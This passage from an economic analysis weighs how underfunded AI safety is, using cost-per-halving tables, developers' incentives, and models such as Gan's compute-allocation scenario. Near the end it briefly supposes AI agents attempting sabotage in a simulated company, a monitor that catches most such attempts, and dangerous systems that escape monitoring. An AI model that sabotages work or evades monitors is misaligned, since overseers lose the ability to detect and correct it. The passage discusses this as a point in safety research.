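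A simpler benchmark is the share of research that goes to safety. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devotes to safety is less than a fifth of that share. But the one-third target isn't based on a cost-benefit calculation, and it covers more kinds of work than Anthropic's figure does.

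### A thousandfold shortfall or a small one

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, claims that AI safety is underfunded by more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a thousandfold. It compares Jones's range of 1% to 8% of American GDP with world spending of "just over $100m" in 2024, for which it gives no source, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. The upper figure should be higher by the post's own method, because 8% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion, not the $1.5 trillion it uses.

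This comparison exaggerates the shortfall in two ways. The $100 million figure is too small to include what developers spend, and it is far below spending in 2026. Jones's range is higher than his assumptions imply because of the mismatch in units.

The shortfall then depends mainly on how much it costs to halve the risk. The table assumes a 5% risk, all of it removable, and spreads the spending that would be best for society evenly over ten years.

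| Cost of each halving | Best spending a year | Compared with $100 million | Compared with $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.7 billion | 17 times | 0.4 times |
| $10 billion | $14 billion | 135 times | 3.4 times |
| $100 billion | $102 billion | 1,020 times | 26 times |
| $1 trillion | $690 billion | 6,900 times | 170 times |
| $10 trillion | $3.6 trillion | 36,000 times | 890 times |

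A thousandfold shortfall relative to $4 billion requires each halving to cost more than $10 trillion. So people should believe in the largest shortfall if they think the risk is high and safety spending works poorly but is still worthwhile. At the other end of the table, current spending would already be more than enough. The shortfall in the last row is somewhat too large, because people who had given up 12% of their income for a decade would value further safety less.

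Safety spending includes the cost of delaying AI as well as the cost of research. If AI would otherwise add 3% to American GDP next year, holding it back for that year costs nearly $900 billion. Nobody could spend trillions of dollars a year on safety researchers, and $3.6 trillion is more than three times this year's investment in the whole AI industry, so budgets as large as those in the bottom two rows are better understood as a case for slowing down than for more grants.

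One argument that the gap is small relies on a different kind of harm. In Tsoy's model of chatbots that make mistakes, much of the damage falls on the firms that use them. If outsiders lose only as much as the company does, its owners stop reducing the risk just one halving too early. That assumption may be fair for faulty products, but not for extinction.

If owners fear for their own lives, as Barnett argues, their private stake is larger. In the most favourable case above, where founders own 0.2% of the company and value their lives at $100 billion each, they stop about three halvings too early instead of nearly twelve. If each halving costs $10 billion, they still under-invest by $33 billion.

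*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the danger itself, objecting that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering what it would gain by harming or helping them. If that reasoning lowers the risk from 5% to 0.1%, society's best spending falls only from $135 billion to $79 billion, and the owners spend nothing. Doubts about the danger therefore close the gap only if it is almost certain that there is no danger, or if safety is also very expensive. With a 0.1% risk, society's best spending would fall to zero once each halving of the risk cost more than about $2.4 trillion.

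A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post objects that the same money could save far more lives elsewhere, since the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. This would matter to a donor who could fund either. In the example where each $10 billion halves the risk, saving one more American life costs about $2,900 when the owners stop spending. A donor who counts only American lives and refuses to pay more than $5,000 for each would add about $8 billion to the owners' $18 billion. If she counts everyone in the world equally, she would add about $54 billion. Both amounts are well short of what a government using the usual value of life would want to spend, but many times what donors give now.

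### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, so modelers have to assume a figure, and their assumptions differ widely. In Baker's example of a cyberattack, each halving of the risk costs $6 million. In Jones's baseline, it costs $29 trillion, nearly five million times as much. In Jones's simulations, spending a year's GDP on safety removes anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, a range that is reasonable given how little is known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

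Gan gives the most detailed account of what extra safety spending might do. His model follows a developer through 18 months in which its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at everything. The developer starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger. A regulator then moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, which reduces the total services customers receive by 11.5%. This lowers the chance that people permanently lose control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

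In both cases, the total danger over the period falls by nearly half. The lost services equal about 2.1 months of the average amount. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, that is about $12 billion in sales, so Gan's scenario implies a cost per halving close to the $10 billion assumed above. This agreement is mostly a coincidence. Gan took the risks and the effect of safety research from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes his results as a scenario built from judgments, not as estimates.

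The structure of his model is more informative than its numbers. Safety knowledge gained early protects against every later system, so the same money does more good in the first months than in the last. If safety improves anyway, for example because researchers learn from better models, extra computing improves it relatively little. Slowing capability research can also help, because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But it also adds risk, because the developer spends longer running each dangerous system.

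Researchers can measure how well a particular safeguard works in tests. Suppose a monitoring system costs $100 million and catches 90% of AI agents' attempts to sabotage a simulated company. That is equivalent to halving the number of undetected attempts about 3.3 times, at about $30 million per halving. But this figure applies to real catastrophes only if the most dangerous systems behave as the tested ones did. If half the real danger comes from systems that the monitor can't catch at all, even catching every attempt by the others would only halve the danger.

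Safety research may also reduce risk in jumps rather than smoothly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that approaches such as AI with mathematically proven guarantees would need scientific breakthroughs. It suggests that companies do too little of this exploratory work because the upfront costs are high and others can easily use the results. Suppose a $50 billion research programme would achieve nothing until it was complete, and would then cut the risk from 5% to 1%. If risk fell smoothly with spending, the owners would spend $18 billion on safety. They would spend nothing on this programme, because on average it would save them only $40 billion, even though it would save society $136 trillion.
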